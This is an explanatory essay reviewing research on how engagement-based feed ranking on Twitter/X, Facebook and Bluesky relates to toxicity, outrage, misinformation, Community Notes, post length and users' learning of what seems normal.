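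The clearest falls were in things people do privately, such as opening comment sections. On Twitter, participants liked and posted about as much as before. Milli and colleagues note that likes and shares also didn't fall when Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts down people's feeds on X. Toxic posts seem to hold people's attention without earning much approval. Showing them would therefore do little to raise engagement if a ranking counted only likes, but would do more if it also counted time spent or comment sections opened.

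A companion survey of 4,120 people supports this reading. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though doing so took time and earned them nothing. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that the posts made people curious.

In the field experiment, participants who saw less toxicity also wrote less toxic posts and comments, with average toxicity falling by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. If that pattern holds generally, a ranking that promotes toxic posts also leads people to write more of them.

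This is the best causal evidence that toxicity raises engagement, but toxicity is broader than political hostility. The software would hide insults whether or not they were political.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues checked whether Twitter's ranking gave hostile political posts extra reach. Their 806 participants lived in the United States, used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each participant's ranked feed, covering the screen so that the participant could not read the tweets. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed.

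Each participant saw the two sets of tweets shuffled together. For every tweet, they reported what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also rated how far left or right it was, whether it attacked the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. Because everyone rated tweets from both of their own feeds, differences between people cannot explain the results.

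| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 SD |
| Anger the reader felt, political tweets | +0.37 SD |
| Partisanship (distance from the political centre) | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the author's out-group | +0.24 SD |
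| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

The SD here is the standard deviation of the answers about the chronological tweets. Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Participants were thus already following plenty of hostile accounts, and the ranking showed them more hostile tweets. It also showed them more from their opponents, whose share of political tweets rose from 11% to 16%.

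Milli and colleagues expected the ranked tweets to leave people happier and less angry, since platforms test whether users come back and unpleasant feeds might drive them away. But participants reported more of all four emotions surveyed: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness.

The ratings came from readers, who may misjudge an opponent's tone, but labels of the same tweets from the language model GPT-4 showed a similar pattern. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. Participants reported their feelings about each side immediately after reading a tweet, so the −0.17 SD change reflects a momentary reaction and may not last until the next day.

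A later experiment on another platform, Bluesky, supported the finding on content. A feed that ranked posts by engagement raised outrage and political content by about 37% before the 2024 US election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026).

### X's feed and its users' values

Unlike the chronological feed, Twitter's ranked feed included tweets from strangers, so some of the extra hostility in the audit may have come from the wider pool of accounts rather than from the ordering. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, avoided this problem by focusing on posts from accounts that people already followed and measuring which of those posts X was more likely to put in the For You feed.

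The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the security of society. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the values with a ranking of how much the feed amplified them. A correlation of +1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, −1 that one was the reverse of the other, and 0 that they were unrelated.

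Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well (a correlation of 0.302), with no difference between the parties. But the values X amplified from among those posts correlated negatively with people's own (−0.150). So people chose accounts that broadly shared their values, and the feed tended to promote the posts from those accounts that fitted those values less well.

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
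|---|---|---|
| What the feed amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What users liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| What users reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| What users replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but some of their replies are objections. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet X's formula weights them far more heavily than likes. A Democrat who argues with a post about traditional families may therefore see more such posts, argue with those too, and so train the model to show even more.

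This account fits the figures, but the study was observational and did not vary what people replied to. The data on behaviour cover only 961 interactions by 149 people, of which 6.8%, or about 65, were replies. The correlation for Democrats' replies is also close to zero. According to Stanford University's article on the research, users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That claim is too broad, because likes and reposts in the paper showed the opposite pattern.

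The gap between the parties has no settled explanation. In a replication by the same team, the correlation was again negative for Democrats, at −0.199, but slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.037. The values X amplified most included tradition, societal security and obeying rules, while it demoted posts about caring and concern for others. Such a feed could suit Republicans better regardless of what users replied to. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that X might contain more right-wing material, or that Democrats might be quicker to argue, and declined to speculate further.

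The study also measured values rather than hostility. A polite post praising tradition counts as misaligned for a reader who ranks tradition last, so the negative correlation alone cannot show that the feed favours insults.

Better evidence that angry replies bring more angry posts comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. He responded to the paper by writing that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor". According to Bier, X knew that angry replies caused people to see more of this content, so in July 2026 it multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends. He said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but 404 Media quotes no data for that, and Bier has an interest in presenting the problem as solved. His description of the mechanism is more credible because it is an admission against X's interest.

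### Do feeds give people what they want?

Defenders of engagement ranking can answer that people choose what to click, and a feed that learns from their choices gives them what they want. Economists call the wants people show through behaviour revealed preferences, and those they report when asked stated preferences. There are good reasons to trust behaviour. Survey respondents may describe the person they would like to be, and someone who claims to want serious news may never open any. In Twitter's internal tests, people also spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one.

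Participants in Milli and colleagues' study wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 SD, which supports this defence. Among political tweets, though, they wanted to see the ranked ones less, by 0.18 SD. The defence is therefore weakest on politics, where critics say the harm occurs.

People can also enjoy something and still regret it. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the items that matched their actual wants, and enjoyed them more. These items were often more sensational. But afterwards people felt their time had been less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A company that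 tracked only clicks would see the enjoyment straight away but would see the regret only much later, if users left.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give the example of someone who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist reading the comments beneath them. The more such posts the feed shows, the more this person engages and the worse off they are. To look for such cases, the researchers ran a survey experiment that asked participants how much money they would need to read similar posts again. Participants seemed to want more for reading a hateful post than a neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. Swearing didn't change the amount they wanted, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining than a milder version.

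Instead of relying on clicks, a platform could ask people what they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this using the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated. They scored a tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept each participant's ten highest-scoring tweets. The resulting feed contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between the parties than Twitter's ranking.

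The political tweets in the new feed also leaned more towards the reader's own side. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common, so a Democrat would see fewer tweets insulting Democrats but about as many insulting Republicans. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the new feed did not detectably improve how readers felt about the other side.

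This may be partly because there were few tweets to choose from. Twitter had selected about half of the 20 tweets because it predicted readers would engage with them, and civil posts from opponents may have been rare among them. When Milli and colleagues changed the rule to rank hostile tweets lower in a tie, the feed contained much less hostility without showing readers more posts from their own side. They also cite research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group. People may favour their own party more deliberately than they favour their own race or religion.

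Many platforms already use some survey answers in their rankings, and some have found that this helps to keep users. But engagement still dominates, because only a few of the people who scroll answer surveys. Facebook users in the toxicity experiment also saw 27% fewer adverts, which suggests that a less provocative feed might reduce a platform's advertising revenue.

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that hiding toxic posts made users feel worse. They hid such posts from some of their 664 participants on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, and their symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 SD. Hiding a similar number of harmless posts had no such effect. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers rather than from big accounts. Where the researchers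 could tell which party a hidden political post favoured, it was usually the participant's own.

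## Why the score takes no account of truth

A ranking that treats angry and grateful replies alike also treats true and false posts alike, unless people react to them differently. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code that X published in 2026, counts about sixty predictions for each post, all about what the viewer might do rather than whether the post is accurate.

Suppose one post correctly reports that a council spent £2 million on a bike lane, and another puts the cost at £20 million. If the model predicts that a viewer has a 5% chance of liking either post and a 1% chance of replying, both score 0.075 (0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.01), because the formula has no term for accuracy.

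Suppose people who know the real cost correct the false post in the replies. X multiplies its weights by predicted probabilities, not by reply counts, so a correction adds no points directly. But the correction is recorded as a reply, and the model may then predict more replies from similar viewers. If the predicted chance of a reply rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the false post gains 0.05 points and scores 0.125. To catch up, the accurate post would have to be three times as likely to earn a like. When the author and the viewer follow each other, the reply weight is 20 instead of 5, so the same change adds 0.20 points.

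Inaccuracy can lower a post's score if it leads people to report the post. A report has a weight of −234, so an extra chance of about 1 in 4,700 that someone reports the post would cancel the 0.05 points. But people can also report true posts they dislike, and the formula subtracts just as much for those reports.

### When false stories have the advantage

A score that treats true and false posts alike favours a false post only if that post draws more of the reactions the score counts. Whoever writes a false post has some freedom to make this happen. A reporter covering a council's budget has to use the real figures, but someone inventing a story can pick whichever figure will most surprise or infuriate readers. This freedom helps less when the truth is already surprising or infuriating, as in a real corruption scandal.

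*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the best-known evidence that false stories spread further than true ones. The researchers traced about 126,000 chains of retweets between 2006 and 2017, each starting with a claim that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the original posters' followers and activity. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

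Novelty may be part of the reason. Vosoughi and colleagues compared the claims people retweeted with a sample of tweets those people could have seen in the previous 60 days, and found that false claims differed more from the earlier tweets than true ones did. Replies to false claims also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, joy and trust. The researchers did not claim to have shown that novelty caused the retweets.

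Critics have questioned the sample because fact-checkers tend to investigate claims that are important or in dispute, so the true claims they confirm are unlike most accurate news. Vosoughi and colleagues had tried to address this by having three students check 13,240 further chains that no fact-checker had covered, and the results were nearly identical. But the students found those chains with rumour-detection software, so ordinary accurate reporting was probably still scarce in the extra sample.

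Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander later compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people. The two kinds had spread in indistinguishable patterns (Stanford University, 2021). *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) concludes that true and false stories differ mainly in infectiousness, meaning how readily people pass them on. This does not contradict the 70% gap, but a platform could not detect a false story from the shape of its spread.

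### People or the ranking?

Vosoughi and colleagues found that false claims still spread further than true ones after they removed automated accounts, and concluded that human behaviour was responsible. Removing bots does not separate people's choices from the effects of a ranked feed. The dates are more helpful, since users were retweeting from a chronological feed for most of the period studied, before Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016.

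Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, ran a newer test on seven platforms, including X, Bluesky, Truth Social and LinkedIn. To avoid relying on the stories that fact-checkers choose to check, they collected more than 10 million posts with links to news sites, mostly from January 2024, and used experts' ratings of each site's reliability. They compared posts by the same user to rule out differences in people's followings as an explanation. A user's links to the least reliable sites received about 7% more likes and reshares than their links to the most reliable ones.

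The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so ranking cannot be its only cause. On X, the only platform where the researchers could count views, low quality was only a fifth as strongly linked to views as to engagement. X's ranking at the time may have limited the reach of low-quality posts, or the people who reshared them may have had few followers.

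The 7% cannot be compared directly with the earlier 70%, because unreliable sites also publish true articles. Much of the gap seemed to come from weak engagement with large newspapers such as *The New York Times*, rather than unusually high engagement with unreliable sites. X's ranked feed also demotes traditional news outlets, but that cannot explain the result on Mastodon. Reliable sites still received far more engagement in total, because people posted many more links to them. Mosleh and colleagues could not include Facebook, Instagram or TikTok.

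These results support only a weak form of a common criticism of X. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the media researcher Gregor Wiedemann argued in January 2026 that X's model had learnt to favour what draws attention, and that disinformation and insults quickly draw reactions. Users reacted slightly more to unreliable sources, but in 2024 only a small part of that difference showed up in views. X has since rebuilt its ranking, and nobody has published the same comparison for the new system.

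### Outrage and the decision to share

In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) tested whether outrage helps misinformation spread, defining misinformation as false and misleading information. They analysed more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets from 2017 and 2020–21, again judging links by the reliability of their source. On Twitter, the odds that a response contained outrage were on average 86% higher for links to misinformation sources than for links to trustworthy ones. When they compared links posted by the same users, the odds were 57% higher.

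Tweets that provoked outrage got more shares, whether or not the source was trustworthy. The link between outrage and sharing was stronger for misinformation in two of the Twitter datasets and stronger for trustworthy news in a third. It is unclear whether the outrage led to the sharing, since a widely shared tweet reaches more people who might reply angrily.

Clearer evidence of cause came from an experiment in which McLoughlin and colleagues showed 730 Americans 20 headlines that fact-checkers had rated true or false, some chosen to provoke outrage. Outrage made participants more willing to share a headline, by about the same amount whether it was true or false. Overall, they were about as willing to share false headlines as true ones. In a companion experiment, 745 other people rated the headlines' accuracy. They could generally tell true from false, and outrage had no detectable effect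 on this ability. This suggests that people can judge a headline's accuracy but don't use that judgement to decide whether to share it.

On Facebook, links with more angry reactions also got more shares from people who had not opened them. The same was true of links that drew other emotions, so the pattern is not specific to anger. McLoughlin and colleagues suggest that outrage may also protect a sharer's reputation, because someone who shares a false story about a politician can later say that it would have been outrageous if true.

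The Berkman Klein Center's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024) quotes the researchers as warning that algorithms may promote an article even when users are angry because it contains misinformation. In Northwestern University's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online, new Northwestern study suggests* (2024), William Brady, one of the researchers, said that "both algorithms and human psychology are to blame". None of their studies varied how posts were ranked, so their evidence is mainly about psychology.

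### How much misinformation people see

The main objection to this is that most people see very little misinformation. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), a review by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, finds that average exposure is low and that a small group accounts for most of it. Around the 2016 US election, untrustworthy sites made up 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. During and just after that campaign, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to links from dubious sites. However, Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

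Large totals can mislead. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but those posts were an estimated 0.004% of what Americans saw in their feeds. Counting shares also exaggerates how much fake news people read, because people share different things from what they read. Budak and colleagues cite research in which fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Vosoughi's and McLoughlin's results rely heavily on sharing, so they call for caution.

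Budak and colleagues also argue that critics blame algorithms too much and audience demand too little. In a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, the ranked feed showed people less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did. That counts against the idea that ranking must promote falsehood, though Facebook did not rank purely by engagement at the time and also demoted posts that fact-checkers had rated false.

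Researchers still disagree about the size of the problem. *Scientific American* mentions a commentary in *Nature* arguing that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think. One reply to the objection that average exposure is low is that the average hides heavy users. On a platform with 100 million users, 1% is a million people. *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (Iyer, 2024) describes the outsized role of "supersharers" in spreading fake news on Twitter around the 2020 election. Budak and colleagues agree and want platforms to measure exposure among the heaviest users. But many of those people seek out such material and already hold extreme views, so their exposure is weak evidence that a feed polarised them.

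A second reply is that the counts leave out posts that mislead without being false. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines, combining how persuasive a post was with how many people saw it. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* contrasts a false story about microchips in the vaccine with a factual article about a healthy young person who died after receiving it. MIT Sloan (2024) explains that the factual kind was less persuasive per view but reached far more people. In total, vaccine-sceptical posts that fact-checkers had not flagged discouraged vaccination an estimated 46 times as much as those they had flagged.

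Politics may work in a similar way, though the vaccine study did not measure that. A true story about one violent supporter of a party can leave readers with a false picture of the party's other supporters, and a count of untrustworthy sites would miss this.

Most of the evidence on exposure also comes from the United States and western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect more false content elsewhere, partly because platforms spend less on finding it there. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries outside the United States.

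### Adding accuracy from outside the score

Since the score contains no measure of truth, a platform that wants accurate posts to do better has to add one. Facebook did this by paying outside organisations to check claims and demoting the posts they rated false. Fact-checkers can examine only a fraction of what people post. A demotion can also be too small to matter, and Facebook found that halving a score does little to a post with a billion points.

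A platform can cover far more posts by judging their sources than by checking each one. But this method penalises accurate articles from unreliable sites and misses false ones from reputable sites. It also depends on the company's current policy. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that reactions to posts by 40 news organisations fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to non-news pages rose. Low-quality sources lost the most. When Facebook reversed its policy in 2025, reactions to news rose again, especially for low-quality sources, although the data cover only the first weeks of that year.

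X relies on Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note beneath a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. During the period researchers have studied, a note did not automatically lower a post's score. It could still affect the ranking indirectly, because readers who saw it might decide not to repost, and those decisions feed into later predictions. Unlike a correction in the replies, a note does not itself count as engagement.

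*Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of notes on reposts, using posts from March to June 2023. Once a note appeared, a post received 46.1% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only 11.6%. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that about three-quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared.

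*The trust consensus paradox*, by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found that notes took a median of more than 15 hours to appear. In a sample of popular false claims about two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

The delay may explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the system significantly reduced engagement with misleading tweets. Notes can work well on the tweets that get them in time but still have little effect on total engagement.

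X has accepted notes by AI writers since late 2025, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Software can draft a correction within minutes, but the note still has to win support from raters who usually disagree. ISD argues that this is especially difficult on polarising topics. If Democrats and Republicans split over a note on a false claim about one of their parties, X does not display the note, even if it is correct.

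## Why short, simple posts suit the system, and how posters adapt

Short posts suit engagement-based ranking because the model learns from reactions. An hour spent on short posts gives it more reactions than an hour on long articles, and each reaction is easier to interpret. None of the weights that X has published directly rewards a post for being short.

Suppose a user can read either posts, at half a minute each, or 1,200-word articles, at five minutes each. In an hour, they would get through 120 posts or 12 articles. If the platform records four things about each item (whether the user liked it, replied to it or shared it, and how long they stayed), the posts yield 480 observations and the articles 48. These figures are illustrative. Many users give a post only a second or two, which would widen the gap, and even a skipped post gives the model some information.

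A user who abandons an article halfway may have disagreed with it, got bored or reached their bus stop, and a user who likes it may have liked any of its arguments. If the same material is split into ten posts, each on one subject, the user might like the two about cycling and skip the one about council tax, and the model can learn which subjects interest them. Single-subject posts are also easier to match to users. X's software sums up each post in a single list of numbers, so a post only about cycling can match a keen cyclist closely, while an article on cycling, tax and local corruption probably won't match anyone as well. If the model guesses wrong, a short post wastes only a few seconds of the user's time.

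This argument concerns how easily a model learns. A platform may still prefer longer posts, as it does when it ranks videos by seconds watched. Some reasons for brevity are also unrelated to ranking. *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success* (2019) points out that short messages suit small screens and that many platforms have imposed length limits.

### What brevity costs an argument

Someone might comment on a bike lane, "I'm glad the council wants safer cycling, but £2 million is a lot for this road, and I'd like to see whether Mill Lane would have been cheaper." At 143 characters, this comment is too long for the 140-character limit that Twitter had until November 2017. "£2 million on that road was a waste" fits easily. The short version keeps the complaint but drops the writer's support for safer cycling and their uncertainty about the cost of the alternative. A cyclist who read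 it could reasonably think the writer opposes bike lanes.

Twitter doubled the limit to 280 characters that November, which let researchers test whether people argue better when they have more room. Jaidka, Zhou and Lelkes (2019), in *Brevity is the Soul of Twitter*, looked for a jump in the quality of political discussion when the limit changed. They collected almost 400,000 replies to members of Congress from the 100 days before and the 100 days after. They used software to label replies that contained abuse, slurs or threats, replies that gave reasons or evidence, and replies that tried to check facts or solve a problem.

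After Twitter doubled the length limit for tweets, replies were more polite and less often abusive, and more of them gave reasons. But they also showed less empathy and respect for other people's views, the researchers report in Good Authority's *Twitter got somewhat more civil when tweets doubled in length*. The extra space seems to have made people more formal without making them warmer, which complicates the idea that short posts sound hostile because writers have no room to be kind.

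The effects were small. Good Authority puts the daily shift in the quality of discussion at just over 1% of the average. Philadelphia Magazine's *Penn Study Finds People Who Send Longer Tweets Are Less Mean* reports a gain in civility of about 1.5 percentage points among people who used the extra space. It reports that only 4% of the political messages were uncivil initially, so 1.5 points would be a large proportional change if both figures use the same measure. Yphtach Lelkes, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the new limit gave people room to explain why they were telling somebody to get lost.

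Everyone on Twitter got the longer limit within a short period, so the researchers had no comparison group of users who kept the old one. Debates in Congress that winter could also have affected the replies. In Annenberg School for Communication's *Brevity is the Soul of Twitter*, Lelkes also warned against using the result to compare platforms, because Facebook and Twitter differ in much more than post length.

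The link from brevity to polarisation is an inference. Jaidka and colleagues analysed what people wrote to politicians, but did not measure whether readers came to dislike the other party more or moved further from it on policy. Their result is also little evidence about short video. A speaker can show good faith or contempt through face and voice in a few seconds, so a 15-second clip may not lose the same things as a 140-character tweet.

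Short posts also reach people whom long ones do not. In *How social media users get their news*, Stepnik and Gray (2026) followed Australian social media users over time, including some who said they avoided the news. The news avoiders still repeatedly came across major events through memes, hot takes and comment threads. Without simplified accounts, people who would never open a newspaper article may not learn about such events at all.

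### Likes as a score

Platforms show people how well their posts did by displaying the number of likes and shares beneath each one. In *How Twitter Gamifies Communication*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that these numbers change people's aims when they post. People normally talk for many reasons, such as to persuade, to make friends or to work out what is true, and they rarely know how well they have done. Games are enjoyable partly because the aim is simple and the score is clear, and Twitter users can get the same pleasure by making likes and shares their aim.

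Nguyen thinks that likes are a poor substitute for the original aims, even though they reflect real readers' judgements. People tend to press "like" on first impression, and someone who comes round to a difficult idea three weeks later is unlikely to go back and find the tweet. The total also doesn't measure how much a post meant to each reader, so a remark that mildly pleases fifty people scores higher than one that changes a single person's mind. Nguyen compares this with the film site Rotten Tomatoes, where a film scores 100% if every critic considers it slightly above average, but 50% if half find it brilliant and half find it baffling. And if everyone pursues the same number, people who had many different reasons for talking in a community end up with the same one.

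Nguyen calls the lasting form of this change value capture. People start with values that are subtle and hard to express. An institution then offers them a simplified version, usually a number, which comes to motivate them in place of their original values. In one of Nguyen's examples, someone takes up exercise for their health, buys a step counter and ends up caring mainly about steps.

Simple targets can help people. A runner who tracks weekly mileage instead of "health" may well become healthier. Nguyen accepts this, as long as the runner can drop the target when their knees start to hurt. But Twitter's users cannot change what Twitter counts, and they see the like count whenever they look at a post.

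Nguyen calls the score an invitation, which users can decline, and gives no estimate of how many accept it. Some users treat follower numbers purely as a means, for example to gain influence for a cause, and won't post anything that would damage it. *Why Twitter does not gamify communication*, a reply in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, rejects Nguyen's diagnosis altogether.

That number may matter less for the content of feeds than it seems. The political parties that told Facebook's researchers they had turned more negative after 2018 presumably wanted votes and saw likes and shares as a way to get them. Their posts could have become harsher without any change in their values.

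### Learning outrage from reactions

If likes and shares teach people what to post, users should express more outrage after their outraged posts have attracted many likes and shares. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), looked for this pattern in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less political, had tweeted about the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane.

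When a user's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual, they expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The researchers allowed for how often each person tweeted, how many followers they had and how well their other tweets did. Likes and shares for negative emotion in general had a weaker effect on the political group and no detectable effect on the other group.

The effect was smaller for people who had been on Twitter longer. Brady and colleagues suggest that these users had already adjusted to their audience. If so, the 2–3% understates how much people learn over the years. They also expect larger changes in accounts with big followings, where a successful tweet can bring far more than double the usual response. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither shows how much angrier a typical user becomes in the long run.

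To test cause and effect, the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose between an outraged tweet and a neutral one, "posted" it to a simulated network and saw how many likes it received. In one experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them increasingly often. In the other, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those. So people can learn to post either kind of tweet, depending on which gets more likes. A feed's ranking affects this by determining how many people see each post.

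The researchers gave participants an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. The experiments therefore show that people can learn what an audience rewards, but not how much they would care about likes without that incentive. Brady and colleagues also measured only what people expressed, and they raise the possibility that users keep writing outraged posts after they stop feeling outraged.

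Molly Crockett, another of the researchers, told Axios (*Online outrage's feedback loop*, 2021) that likes and shares set up "a competitive market for outrage expressions". Ceylan and Wood claim in *From likes to trusts* (2026) that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn likes even when they are wrong. They propose rewarding accurate posts, and report that this can reduce misinformation while people stay as engaged as before.

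Politicians are among the people with the most to gain from attention, and their behaviour has changed as this research would predict. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *American Politicians Have Become Less Civil on Twitter Over Time* reports a long-term decline in the civility of their tweets. But American politics also grew more bitter outside Twitter over the same years, so the trend alone cannot show that politicians learned to be less civil from the likes they received.

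### Learning what seems normal

People also copy those around them. In the experiments by Brady and colleagues, participants scrolled through 12 tweets from their new network, then chose their first tweet before receiving any likes. When three-quarters of the tweets they had seen expressed outrage, participants were about five times as likely to choose an outraged tweet as a neutral one. When all 12 were neutral, they were more likely to choose a neutral one.

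The Twitter data fit this too. Users whose networks were more politically extreme expressed more outrage, even after the researchers controlled for the users' own politics. Likes influenced these users less, perhaps because they could already see what their group approved of. Angry people may also choose to follow extreme accounts.

Copying others works well when a feed gives a fair picture of them. Suppose that one in ten political posts by a party's supporters is furious, but furious posts make up three in ten of those at the top of the feed. A new user who judges by the feed will think that fury is three times as common as it is, and may write accordingly. (These figures are invented.)

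In *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, Brady and colleagues later tested this process in four experiments with 7,295 people. They ranked political posts in a simulated social network by different kinds of engagement. The ranked feeds contained a larger share of moral, emotional posts favouring the reader's own side than people had actually posted. Participants then overestimated how normal such posts were. Those who overestimated this more also tended to say they would post more of them, and the researchers' analysis suggests that the feed affected intentions through this misperception.

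These results concern intentions in a simulation, and people often don't do what they say they will. The researchers also tested a bridging-based ranking, which favours posts valued by people on opposing sides. It reduced moral and emotional content, but participants then underestimated how common some of it was, so a calmer feed can also mislead people about each other.

In The Conversation's *Social media algorithms warp how people learn from each other, research shows*, Brady argues that people fall for this because the habits involved used to be useful. In a small community, it makes sense to notice who is breaking moral rules, because punishing them helps everyone else cooperate, and to learn from people with prestige. On a ranked feed, rule-breakers appear constantly and anyone can fake prestige, so the same habits mislead people. Issues in Science and Technology's *Beware the Funhouse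 Mirror* (2026) reports a similar argument by the psychologist Jay Van Bavel, who compares social media to a mirror that distorts society's reflection.

### Ranking as a selection environment

If enough people adapt their posts to what the ranking rewards, even users who have never seen a ranked feed are affected. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, calls ranking a selection environment. It rewards some messages, posters learn which ones spread, and the supply of posts available to everyone gradually changes. Clementson's argument is about misinformation, but it applies equally well to hostility.

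It also offers a way to reconcile some conflicting findings. During the 2020 US election, researchers changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months without detectably changing several political attitudes, whereas Gauthier and colleagues did find shifts in opinion in their experiment on X. Clementson points out that both experiments tested whether a feed changes the person who reads it. Even if feeds never changed their readers, ranking could still make the available posts worse.

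A numerical example shows what such experiments would miss. Suppose 10% of political posts are hostile before a platform introduces ranking, and the ranked feed doubles their share to 20%. Over several years, posters notice what does well, until 20% of their political posts are hostile and the ranked feed shows 40%. An experiment at that point would compare the 40% in the ranked feed with the 20% in a chronological feed. It would not measure the chronological feed's rise from 10% to 20%, which the ranking also caused.

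However, competition for attention is older than ranked feeds. In an interview with Philadelphia Magazine, Lelkes mentioned the view that when many media outlets and politicians compete, the most extreme get the clicks. If so, feeds may have sped up a change that was already happening.

Evidence also suggests that most users do not adapt much. A small number of people write most political posts. MediaCat's *Study* puts the loudest users at 3–6% of the total. The majority, who seldom post about politics, have few chances to learn outrage from likes, and some of the loud minority were probably hostile before they joined. This weakens the idea that ranking turns ordinary users into angry ones. It weakens Clementson's argument less, because a few thousand prolific accounts could change what millions of people read.

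The Bluesky experiment more directly challenges the idea that people copy what their feeds make look normal, because eight weeks of an engagement-ranked feed did not change what participants posted. Eight weeks may be too short, particularly for people with long-settled habits. The experiment also changed what participants saw rather than how many people saw their posts, so it was a better test of whether people copy their feeds than of whether they learn from likes. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that the intentions people reported in the simulated network would turn into posts. In contrast, participants in the experiment that hid toxic content on Facebook and Twitter did write less toxic posts.

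To test the supply argument, researchers would need a record of everything people post, including what no feed promoted. They could follow a fixed set of accounts before and after a company changes its ranking weights, and compare them with accounts on a platform that kept its weights the same. The set should be fixed because the supply can also change through turnover, if angry newcomers find an audience while milder users give up and leave. X has cut the weight of replies since 2023, so if posters respond to the ranking, posts designed to start arguments should have become rarer there than they would otherwise have been.

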